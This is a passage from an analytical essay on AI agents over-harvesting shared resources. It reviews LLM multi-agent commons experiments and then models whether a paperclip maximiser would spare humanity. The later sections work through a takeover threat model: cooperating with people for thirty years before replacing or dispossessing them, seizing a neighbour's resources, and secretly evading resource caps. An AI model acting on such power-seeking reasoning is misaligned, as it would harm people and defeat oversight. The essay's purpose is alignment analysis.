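where γ is the discount factor. With enough experience of the potato field, the estimates for a full field should approach these values, calculated from *BioBlue*'s regrowth rule and expressed in potatoes per step.

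| Discount factor | Keep the field full | Empty it, then take the regrowth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 1.2 |

A fully trained learner should therefore switch from emptying the field to conserving it as its discount factor passes 0.75.

A patient learner may never learn to wait, because it has to experience the benefit of waiting first. Suppose it has emptied the field and now chooses at random between taking everything and taking nothing. It will leave the field alone for seven steps in a row only once in 128 attempts. Until then, it has not seen what a full field can yield, and its estimates may keep favouring the small harvest it already knows. A designer who saw this agent strip the field might raise its discount factor when the agent needed to explore more.

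How much a learner can observe also affects what it learns. Barfuss and Mann found that in a renewable harvesting task with one agent, a learner that observed the state of its environment imperfectly could reach better results, and faster, than one that observed it fully. Across their environments, agents with imperfect observation often needed more exploration and less weight on future rewards to learn the favourable behaviour. Raising the discount factor therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will learn to conserve.

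### Runs that begin well

The clearest evidence of drift comes from *BioBlue*'s other tasks. In one, the model has to keep two bodily quantities near a target of 100 while random changes push them up and down. The model can raise either one but not lower it, so it has to wait when one is too high.

GPT-4o mini handled both quantities sensibly for about 40 steps in one run. It then began adding to the second quantity at almost every step and finished more than 220 units above the target. In another run, it increased its additions by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99. The quantity was then nearly 11,000 units above its target, and the model received a reward of 325 for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000 for the excess at that step.

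Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar pattern when it had ten units to divide at each step between two goals with diminishing returns. It began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first goal. By the end, the first goal had 1,076 units and the second had 154. The last ten units would have earned almost seven times as much if the model had given them to the second goal.

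Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that these failures resemble runaway optimisation. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the model repeats the pattern of its recent answers, but they didn't test which is right. Repetition seems more likely, because an agent that was optimising the stated rewards would not accept a penalty hundreds of times larger than the gain. GPT-4o mini's cycle in the potato field also looks like repetition, which in that case led to underuse. A long run can therefore lead a model to show either too much restraint or too little.

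The models did these tasks successfully before they failed, so a simple misunderstanding of the rules is unlikely. Their context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) were also far from full. But *BioBlue* selected its printed runs to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often drift occurs.

### Four agents and an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent models in groups of four copies. Each group used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, all smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. Each copy managed the electricity supply of one user, who had solar-style surpluses by day and a shortage at night.

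Every agent needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, which it can keep in a private battery or give to a shared reserve. If it keeps the surplus, it is 2.75 kWh short each night. It can request that amount from the reserve, import it expensively from the grid, or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand.

The reserve holds 60 kWh, starts half full, and regrows logistically, like the plantation. It loses some capacity when it is heavily used or nearly empty. Each agent was prompted to maintain its own service for as long as the run lasted and warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, including itself. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

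The four agents together were 11 kWh short each night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept this shortage fixed and changed how fast the reserve regrew. They describe each condition by its demand-to-yield ratio, the group's shortage divided by the most the reserve can replace in a round. At a ratio of 0.8, the reserve can replace up to 13.75 kWh, which is more than the group needs. At 1.2, it can replace only 9.17 kWh, so the agents have to cut back for the reserve to last.

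The main result is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve regrows fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty throughout. The table shows the average gap over ten runs in each condition, except in the last three rows, which are calculations. The final row comes from applying the experiment's rules to agents that store all their surplus and draw their full shortage from the reserve every night.

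| | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested agents, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested agents, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Agents that show no restraint | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

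All three models sustained the reserve when it could regrow as much as they needed, but drained it when their needs exceeded its regrowth. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve became effectively empty in 29 of the 30 runs, on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. An empty reserve doesn't regrow, so at least 93% of the agents' grid imports came in the second half of the run.

The agents could have kept the reserve from running out with a small cut in demand. At a ratio of 1.2, the group's shortage exceeds the most the reserve can replace by 1.83 kWh a round. If each agent had switched off just under half a kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible demand, the reserve would have lasted, apart from some slow wear.

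Grok's results match those of agents that show no restraint. Such agents also pass the two easier conditions, so a gap of zero there is no evidence that a model plans ahead. Grok did eventually cut its demand. Its groups imported 28 kWh on average from the grid after the reserve ran out, while agents that never cut demand would have imported about 110 kWh. However, Grok's groups appear to have made most of their cuts after the reserve was empty. GPT and Gemini drained the reserve more slowly, so they must have held back to some extent.

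### What a discount factor can and can't explain

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the models with two calculated benchmarks. In one, a planner chooses a single policy for all four agents to maximise the group's service. In the other, each agent chooses its own policy to maximise only its own service. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the policies in both benchmarks keep the reserve above the level at which it grows fastest, in every condition in the table. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't make depletion the best choice in this setting.

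Self-interested agents drain the reserve at a discount factor of 0.90 and conserve it fully at 0.94 or above. In both scarce conditions, GPT's reserve gap falls between the gaps calculated for discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92. Gemini's falls between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's is close to the one for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, but they don't claim to have measured the models' time preferences.

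At a discount factor of 0.90, the benchmark already gives almost exactly the same gaps as agents with no restraint. A lower discount factor could hardly make agents drain the reserve faster, because they gain nothing from electricity beyond what they need. Grok's results would therefore fit a discount factor of 0.5 about as well as 0.90, and would also fit an agent that has no time preference and simply covers tonight's demand.

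The results of a further condition are harder to explain with a fixed discount factor. The researchers made the reserve regrow faster and raised the group's shortage to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. Even impatient agents should conserve more of a reserve that regrows faster, and in the benchmark with a discount factor of 0.90, the gap fell from 0.582 to 0.193. The gap instead rose to 0.630 for the GPT and Gemini groups and to 0.717 for the Grok group.

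No single discount factor on the benchmark's scale fits GPT or Gemini in both conditions. The factors that match these models' behaviour with slow regrowth predict far more conservation with fast regrowth than the models showed. A low enough factor could fit Grok in both conditions, but so could the rule of covering tonight's demand, which gives a gap of about 0.72 with fast regrowth.

The benchmark in this comparison covers only policies that request, contribute and switch off fixed fractions at every round, so a more flexible impatient agent might behave differently. Its solution for self-interested agents is also approximate. Even so, the faster condition is the best test of a short horizon in these experiments, because it shows whether a discount factor inferred from one base can predict what the same model does with another.

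The researchers also repeated the condition with a ratio of 1.2 at a higher reasoning setting, which lets a model work for longer before it answers. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, a difference that could easily be chance, and Grok's barely changed. Poor calculation may therefore have caused much of Gemini's overuse. For the other two models, extra reasoning either didn't lead to the right answer or didn't address the cause of the overuse. Even Gemini's reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it grows fastest.

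Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that their design can't distinguish between limited planning, partial understanding of regrowth and failure to coordinate. But the design largely rules out the kind of drift seen in *BioBlue*. The agents received only the current state in each round, with no record of their earlier actions, so they had no pattern of their own to repeat.

### Forgetting the others and fearing them

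Much of the research on groups uses GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In GovSim, several language-model agents harvest from a shared resource, such as a lake of fish or a pasture. Most groups in the original study failed to preserve the resource.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a version with five agents that couldn't communicate, a pool of 100 units and at most 12 rounds. If the group takes half of a full pool, the rest regrows to 100 by the next round. If the pool falls below 5 units, it collapses. The group can therefore take at most 650 units in total, with 50 in each of the first eleven rounds and all 100 in the last.

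All the agents ran the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but their prompts specified different methods of reasoning. The table shows averages over 50 games in each of three scenarios, called Fishery, Pasture and Pollution.

| Instructed method | Share of the 12 rounds survived | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the others' intentions and choose an action that complements them | 16% | 117 |
| Reason about the situation, then take the most useful action | 26% | 155 |
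| Predict the others' next actions and respond to them | 32% | 207 |
| Form and test hypotheses about the others' strategies | 46% | 262 |
| Reject any action that rests on an arbitrary convention | 59% | 342 |
| Work out from the shared situation how to divide the task | 85% | 400 |

Yuan and colleagues proposed the last method. With the first method, the group emptied the pool in the opening round of every Pollution game. The same model could therefore exhaust a resource immediately or preserve it for most of the game, depending on a few lines of instruction. This makes it hard to treat overuse as a fixed preference of the model.

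Yuan and colleagues then looked at how much each agent asked for in the first round of the Pasture game, and found two errors. Agents that didn't predict the others often worked out how much they could take while still letting the pool regrow fully. They arrived at half the pool, which is correct for a single harvester, but didn't divide it by the number of agents. Five agents making this mistake would ask for 250 units from a pool of 100. These agents were planning for the next round, so a short horizon doesn't explain their behaviour.

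Agents that predicted the others' behaviour made the second error. They expected heavy harvesting and tried to get their share before the resource was gone. Like the rivals in the fish war, each had less reason to spare what it expected others to take. These predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because the other agents ran the same model with the same instructions and reached similar conclusions.

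Both errors persisted in larger groups. With 100 agents sharing the same pool, the sustainable harvest is half a unit each. Under four of the methods, more than a fifth of the agents still asked for at least half the pool. Agents using the hypothesis-testing method also tried to predict what 92 of their 99 neighbours would do, on average. Nearly half of these agents' decisions failed because the answer was too long or unreadable, and the agent then made a default move.

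### One bad round in a long run

Yuan and colleagues also ran games of 120 rounds. In Fishery, agents using their method kept the pool full until the final rounds and then exhausted it. They knew when the game would end, and an optimiser with a fixed deadline normally uses up the resource just before it. In this game, exhausting the pool at the end raises the best possible total from 6,000 to 6,050 units. Someone reading a chart of surviving pools could mistake the final collapse for a failure of restraint.

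Groups did worse in the other two scenarios. Half of them had lost the pool by round 12 in Pasture and by round 28 in Pollution. The agents took almost exactly the sustainable half of the pool in ordinary rounds, then took nearly all of it in a single round. In their written reasoning for that round, they still divided the harvest by the number of agents, but they divided the whole pool instead of only the sustainable half.

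If one of five agents makes this mistake, the group takes 60 units from a full pool, and the remaining 40 can regrow. The pool is lost when the agents make the mistake together, which is more likely when they are copies of one model given the same situation.

The timing of the collapses suggests occasional slips rather than drift, which would produce fewer failures at first and more later. If a Pasture group has the same chance of collapse in every round, and half collapse by round 12, that chance is about 5.6% per round. Such groups would survive 74% of a 12-round game on average. In the separate 12-round games, Pasture groups survived 72%. The same calculation for Pollution gives 88%, close to the 84.5% observed. A constant risk therefore fits both scenarios, though two scenarios are weak evidence.

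A model with this kind of risk can look reliable in a short test. At a risk of 2.4% per round, the figure for Pollution, about three groups in four get through 12 rounds but only one in twenty gets through 120. The agents in these games usually knew the sustainable rate and followed it, so making them more patient would not help. The remedy would be a hard limit on each harvest or an independent check before the agent acts.

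### Human groups and GPT-4

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people with agents built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Each group collected apples from six trees in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when more remain on a tree, but a tree disappears for good if someone takes its last apple, so its minimum viable size is one apple.

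The researchers added a bot that harvested without restraint, and they randomly removed apples up to three times in a run. The people left more apples and more trees standing than the GPT-4 agents did, both with and without communication. Communication helped the GPT-4 agents, but not enough to match the people, for whom it made little difference.

Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents gathered apples at similar intervals and shared them about equally. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the difference between them came from the last apple on each tree, which people tended to leave and GPT-4 agents tended to take. An agent that recognises that this apple is worth far more on the tree than in its basket can avoid the loss without a general habit of taking less.

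The GPT-4 groups usually exhausted the orchard before step 250, so only people took part in a harder version that ran for 1,000 steps with slower regrowth. The people kept about 60% of the trees and a quarter of the maximum number of apples, despite the bot.

This comparison gives little evidence about why GPT-4 failed. The people saw the orchard on a screen, whereas the agents received a written summary of a text map, so the agents may not always have known which apple was the last. The bot also gave every player reason to expect that someone else would take whatever they left. People still conserved the trees with the same bot present, so it didn't make restraint impossible, but it may have affected people and agents differently.

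### Experiments that could separate the causes

The designs differ in which explanations they leave open.

| Experiment | What it helps to exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Potato field (Pihlakas and Kuriakose) | Distrust, because there is only one agent | Short horizon, poor calculation, drift |
| Energy reserve (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Drift from repeating past actions, because the agents don't see them | Short horizon, poor calculation, distrust |
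| GovSim (Yuan and colleagues) | A short horizon in agents that plan for the pool's regrowth | Poor calculation or distrust, depending on the instructions |
| Orchard (Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues) | None of the four | All four |

A few changes to the energy experiment would distinguish between more of the possible explanations. To test for distrust, the researchers could give one agent control of all four users and leave everything else the same. If that agent conserved the reserve and groups of four didn't, sharing would be the cause. If it drained the reserve too, distrust could not be the whole explanation.

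Poor calculation needs a different test. Researchers could tell each agent in the prompt that the reserve will last if everyone uses half a kWh less each night. An agent that had only miscalculated should then follow the advice. One that kept drawing its full shortage from the reserve would be either impatient or doubtful that the others would comply. The single-agent version could distinguish between these two explanations.

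If an agent has a short horizon, a single discount factor should explain its choices across different stocks. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 per round should conserve a potato field, where conserving becomes the better choice at about 0.75, but drain an energy reserve, where conserving requires a factor above 0.9. Researchers could test a model alone on several such stocks, tell it the sustainable rate for each, and estimate its discount factor from its choices. They could then check whether that estimate predicts its behaviour with a new stock. If the estimates differed widely between stocks, the model would not have a stable discount factor.

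Drift is the easiest to isolate because, once a run has gone wrong, the experimenter can show a fresh copy of the model the same current state without the record of earlier steps. In *BioBlue*'s tasks, the current state is enough to choose a sensible action. If the fresh copy acts sensibly and the original doesn't, the record is the cause, and shortening or removing it may be enough to restore restraint.

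## Whether the agent's restraint protects anyone else

A patient paperclip maximiser that owns a forest leaves part of it standing. Some people hope it would also spare the living world, or humanity, for the same reason. Their argument has four premises.

1. The agent has a long horizon.
2. Its output depends on something outside it, such as the biosphere or the human economy.
3. It cannot replace that thing more cheaply.
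4. That thing grows faster than the agent's effective discount rate.

The agent therefore preserves it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two related arguments. Mark Waser argued that cooperation and trade help with almost any goal, so intelligent systems must become ethical. J. Storrs Hall expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically because they would gain from trade.

### What the agent would preserve

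Even if all four premises are true, the agent may preserve very little of what people value. A fully patient maximiser still fells half of a full forest and turns all the new growth into clips. Animals that need a full-grown forest lose their home, and anyone who used to collect wood there gets none. In a human economy, the agent would look after the mines, power stations and workers that supply it, but it would have no reason to support people who supply nothing.

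The growth premise also needs correcting, because the human economy gives the agent yearly supplies as well as growth. The agent adds the two and compares the total with the growth rate of its own machines, which acts as a discount rate. If the economy grows by 3% a year and the machines by 10%, the agent keeps the economy going only when a year's supplies are worth at least 7% of what it would get by dismantling the economy.

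### An agent that needs people for a while

Whether the agent can replace human industry with something more efficient depends on the date. Suppose human industry supplies it with 100 units of base a year through trade. The agent can use 20 of those units each year to build a fully automated industry over thirty years. If it then gives the new industry the land, metal and energy that people were using, that industry will supply 400 units a year. The agent could instead seize everything now, which would yield 2,000 units and end production.

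The table shows what each plan is worth today.

| Effective discount rate | Trade forever | Trade for 30 years, then replace people | Seize everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 12,781 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 3,028 | 2,000 |
| 8% | 1,250 | 1,363 | 2,000 |
| 12% | 833 | 740 | 2,000 |

With these numbers, permanent trade is not the best plan at any discount rate. Impatient agents seize what they can, while patient ones build the substitute because their long horizon makes it worthwhile to invest for thirty years in replacing people. The long horizon therefore doesn't protect people as it was supposed to.

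Permanent trade can be the agent's best option if people can resist seizure. If seizure yielded only 500 units, an agent with a discount rate between about 9% and 20% would trade forever, because it would be too impatient to build a substitute and too weak to gain much by force. People could lose this protection if automation became cheaper or the agent became stronger.

The patient agent would still protect people temporarily. For thirty years, it would lose heavily if the human economy collapsed, so it would help prevent wars and epidemics that threatened its supplies. People might see little difference between it and a permanent ally, apart from its spending on automation.

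Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. Their agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from taking resources by force or other means. They accept Waser's expectation of cooperation only for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

They also give figures that suggest the biosphere would be easy to replace as a source of energy. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. A solar panel that captured a fifth of the sunlight would take 50 days to collect as much energy as the living matter holds. An agent that needed only energy would therefore have little reason to keep the plants.

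The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even with plentiful resources elsewhere, an agent would spare the Earth only if stripping it used up more resources than it yielded. Abundance could still give people more time by changing the order in which the agent took things.

Their model shows why an agent would seize a region, but not whether it would then use up the region's resources or manage them to last. In their worked example, the agent gets energy by burning ordered bits, which never recover, so it has no reason to conserve them.

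### Whether a kinder plan ever yields the most clips

Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a general reply to hopeful arguments about how a paperclip maximiser would treat people. For a kind plan that produces some paperclips, there is generally an unkind plan that produces more, and a maximiser keeps searching until it finds it.

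One of its examples is Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which implies that even a producer who is better at everything can gain from trade. Suppose a person on a plot of land makes one clip a day for the agent, while a machine on the same plot would make 50. The agent gains more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it gains most by replacing them with the machine. Ricardo's law compares trade with no trade and assumes that both sides keep their land.

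Arbital suggests estimating how many clips the agent could get by converting every galaxy within reach, then asking how a kind plan could produce more. This comparison assumes that the agent can convert the galaxies. An agent that still depends on human industry would lose most of its future output by attacking too early. In the example above, the 2% agent gets 2,000 units if it seizes everything at once and the equivalent of 12,781 if it first cooperates for thirty years. Arbital's argument is therefore more reliable about how the agent's plan ends than about what the agent does on a particular date. It also assumes that a replacement will eventually yield more than it uses up, including losses from any resistance.

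Arbital also compares the hopeful argument with a mistake in biology. Before the 1960s, biologists often argued that animals would limit their own breeding to avoid overburdening their environment. Natural selection rarely produces such restraint, because animals that hold back leave more food for those that don't. This is a good reason to doubt that rivals will hold back. It gives little reason to doubt that a forest's only owner will spare some trees, because a sole owner collects the benefits of its own restraint. The owner would spare them because that plan produces the most clips, not out of kindness.

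### The designer's choice of horizon

A longer horizon gives the agent more reason to conserve its resource base, which is why a designer might choose one, but it also gives the agent more reason to acquire new resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) pairs the drive to use resources efficiently with the drive to acquire them.

Suppose the agent owns a plantation, and a neighbour owns another of the same kind with 500 tonnes standing. The last column shows the most the agent would give up, in tonnes of clips, to take the neighbour's forest.

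| Effective discount rate | Forest the agent keeps on its own land | Most it would spend to take the neighbour's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 500 |
| 10% | 250 | 625 |
| 5% | 375 | 1,063 |
| 2% | 450 | 2,525 |
| 1% | 475 | 5,013 |

Past a certain point, making the agent more patient gives it much more reason to seize its neighbour's forest but saves almost no more of its own. Lowering the discount rate from 20% to 5% saves 375 tonnes of forest and roughly doubles what the agent would spend on seizure. Lowering it from 2% to 1% also doubles that spending but saves only 25 more tonnes. As the rate falls further, the agent never keeps more than 500 tonnes, while the value of the neighbour's forest rises without limit.

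Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied this pressure for agents with many possible goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do on average across those goals. An action "tends" to be optimal if, across every possible way of swapping the rewards among situations, at least as many versions favour the action as favour the alternative.

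An agent with a discount factor of 0 is as likely to enter a dead end as a place with many exits, if the reward in each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent that maximises long-run average reward tends to avoid dead ends, including shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

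The same theory predicts some restraint. An agent crossing a room that contains a vase tends not to break it immediately, because breaking it would remove options. However, only the agent's own options count, so the theory doesn't predict that the agent will spare a vase that stands in the way of something more useful.

A short horizon doesn't remove all the pressure. Some of these results hold at every discount factor, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedy agents might accumulate short-term power while very patient ones accumulate long-term power. In the plantation, even the agent with a 20% rate would spend up to 500 tonnes on trees it could fell immediately. The proofs cover only optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

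Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars might help him, but he values the time it would take more than the money, so he doesn't seek it. He considers a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and finds that it would probably lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or allow more choices later. He finds no general lean towards acquiring resources or staying alive.

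The agent might prefer repeated Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game, because each round it survives brings another choice. Critics reply that Gallow's decision problems don't include actions that put the agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, so they can't show whether it would take such actions.

Random desires matter little for a paperclip maximiser, because its goal is known and a larger base usually means more clips. But Gallow is right that the agent must also weigh what it would lose by acquiring more. The 5% agent leaves the neighbour's forest alone if it would lose more than 1,063 tonnes by taking it. Good defences can therefore protect the neighbour even from an agent that would gain from having the trees.

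### Goals with deadlines

Gallow's example of a harmless goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would only delay the milk. But after delivering it, the agent could still spend centuries making sure that the milk had arrived.

Bostrom raised this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never rule out a false memory or a miscount, so it may keep building equipment to check. A goal of delivering milk within ten minutes avoids this, since nothing the agent does after ten minutes can change the result.

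A yearly quota might also limit checking. If the agent seized the Earth to recount this year's clips, people might resist and prevent it from meeting next year's quota. After thousands of recounts, the risk of missing that quota would be far greater than the chance that the count was still wrong. But resistance is less likely to stop a stronger agent, so the quota protects people less as the agent becomes more able to harm them.

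A deadline also removes the agent's reason to leave anything behind, as the final run on the plantation showed. Suppose an agent has one year, 500 tonnes of forest and machines that can cut 150 tonnes a year. It runs the machines all year, and most of the forest survives only because they are slow. The agent has no use for the neighbour's forest because it can't cut all of its own, but it would take the neighbour's machines. It also wouldn't avoid damage that appears after the year ends.

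### Caps, target ranges and satisficing

Instead of changing the horizon, a designer can change the objective so that more clips eventually stop being better.

With a cap, output above a set level has no value to the agent. If the cap is 30 tonnes a year, an agent that starts with a full forest can take 30 tonnes every year, and the forest settles at 816 tonnes. A fully patient maximiser would keep only 500 tonnes. The capped agent also has no use for the neighbour's forest as long as its own supply is secure.

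An agent's supply is never completely secure. Suppose an agent that wants one million clips is 99.9999% sure that it has them, and more checking would raise this to 99.99999%. The extra certainty is worth 0.9 clips on average. If nothing in the objective counts against using resources, the agent should build the checking equipment, however large it is. The designer could add a penalty for using resources, but the penalty would have to account for everything that other people care about.

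A target range goes further by penalising too many clips as well as too few. Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend this for bounded goals, comparing them to the body's needs, where too much of a substance can be as harmful as too little. For goals without a natural limit, they recommend diminishing returns, which make an agent divide its effort among several goals. Neither approach rules out acquiring more resources. An agent with a target range may acquire spare machines and stockpiles in case an accident pushes it out of range, and an agent with diminishing returns still gains something from producing more.

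A correctly written range also doesn't ensure that a trained system will follow it. In BioBlue, the language models that overshot when managing two quantities mostly kept to the target when managing one. On the task with diminishing returns, an explicit hint to balance the goals improved the results but didn't prevent the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training on simple sums of rewards encourages models to push one goal to an extreme. They propose training with diminishing returns instead, but they haven't tested this.

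Satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956, means accepting any plan that meets a threshold for being good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent could satisfice by building a powerful maximiser, since that would almost certainly reach the threshold. The threshold does not rule out plans that go far beyond it.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version, in which AI systems and the economy that builds them should meet several thresholds at once, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in another. The proposal is modelled on the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which sets a minimum for each human need and a maximum for each kind of environmental pressure. A plan that made enough clips by destroying the forest would fail because it would exceed an environmental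 maximum.

This rules out many of the plans that simple satisficing allows, but it protects only what someone has thought to measure. It also gives no guidance when the agent can't meet every threshold. According to O'Neill and colleagues, humanity already exceeds seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people lack essentials, though they cite studies suggesting that everyone's needs could be met within the limits. They argue that it is harder to imagine a paperclip catastrophe from an AI told to meet those needs within the limits than from one told to maximise economic growth. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it with an AI agent.

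They also propose caps on resources, such as limits on the energy that data centres use. Without a cap, greater efficiency often leads people to produce more instead of using less, which economists call the rebound effect. A maximiser does this by design, since it turns any metal it saves into more clips. A cap prevents this but gives a maximiser a reason to evade it. For the 5% agent, secretly gaining another 500 tonnes of forest would be worth 1,063 tonnes of clips. An agent that already has enough would gain much less from evading the cap.

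| Objective | Treatment of the base | Pressure to acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Most clips now | Liquidates it | Takes whatever it can use at once |
| Most clips by a fixed date | May conserve it at first, then clears it | Falls as the date approaches |
| Most clips, 5% discount rate | Keeps 375 tonnes | Moderate |
| Most clips, discount rate near zero | Keeps almost 500 tonnes | Rises without limit as the rate falls |
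| Cap of 30 tonnes a year | Lets the forest settle at 816 tonnes | Low, but extra certainty always has some value |
| Target range for clips | Takes only what the range requires | Low, mainly for reserves and control |
| One threshold for clips | May conserve or destroy it | Unpredictable |
| Thresholds for clips, forest and resource use | Keeps the forest above its minimum | Limited by the thresholds, if they measure the right things |

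### Valuing the forest directly

A designer who wants the forest to survive could also reward the agent for keeping it standing, so that the forest's survival no longer depends on its usefulness. The designer would have to credit a maximiser with a 5% discount rate with 0.25 tonnes of clips a year for every tonne standing to stop it from cutting any of the full plantation. That comes to 250 tonnes a year, five times the most that the forest could supply. If the agent could clear the land for machines that made 400 tonnes of clips a year, the credit would have to rise to 0.45 tonnes a year for every tonne standing.

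Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that an agent that cares a little about a region will still strip it of its resources if they are worth more to the agent elsewhere.

A region may not be safe even if the agent cares about it a great deal, because the agent will reshape it to increase whatever it is credited for. If it is credited for tonnes of standing wood, it has reason to replace a wild forest with whichever trees grow most densely, regardless of what happens to the animals that lived there.
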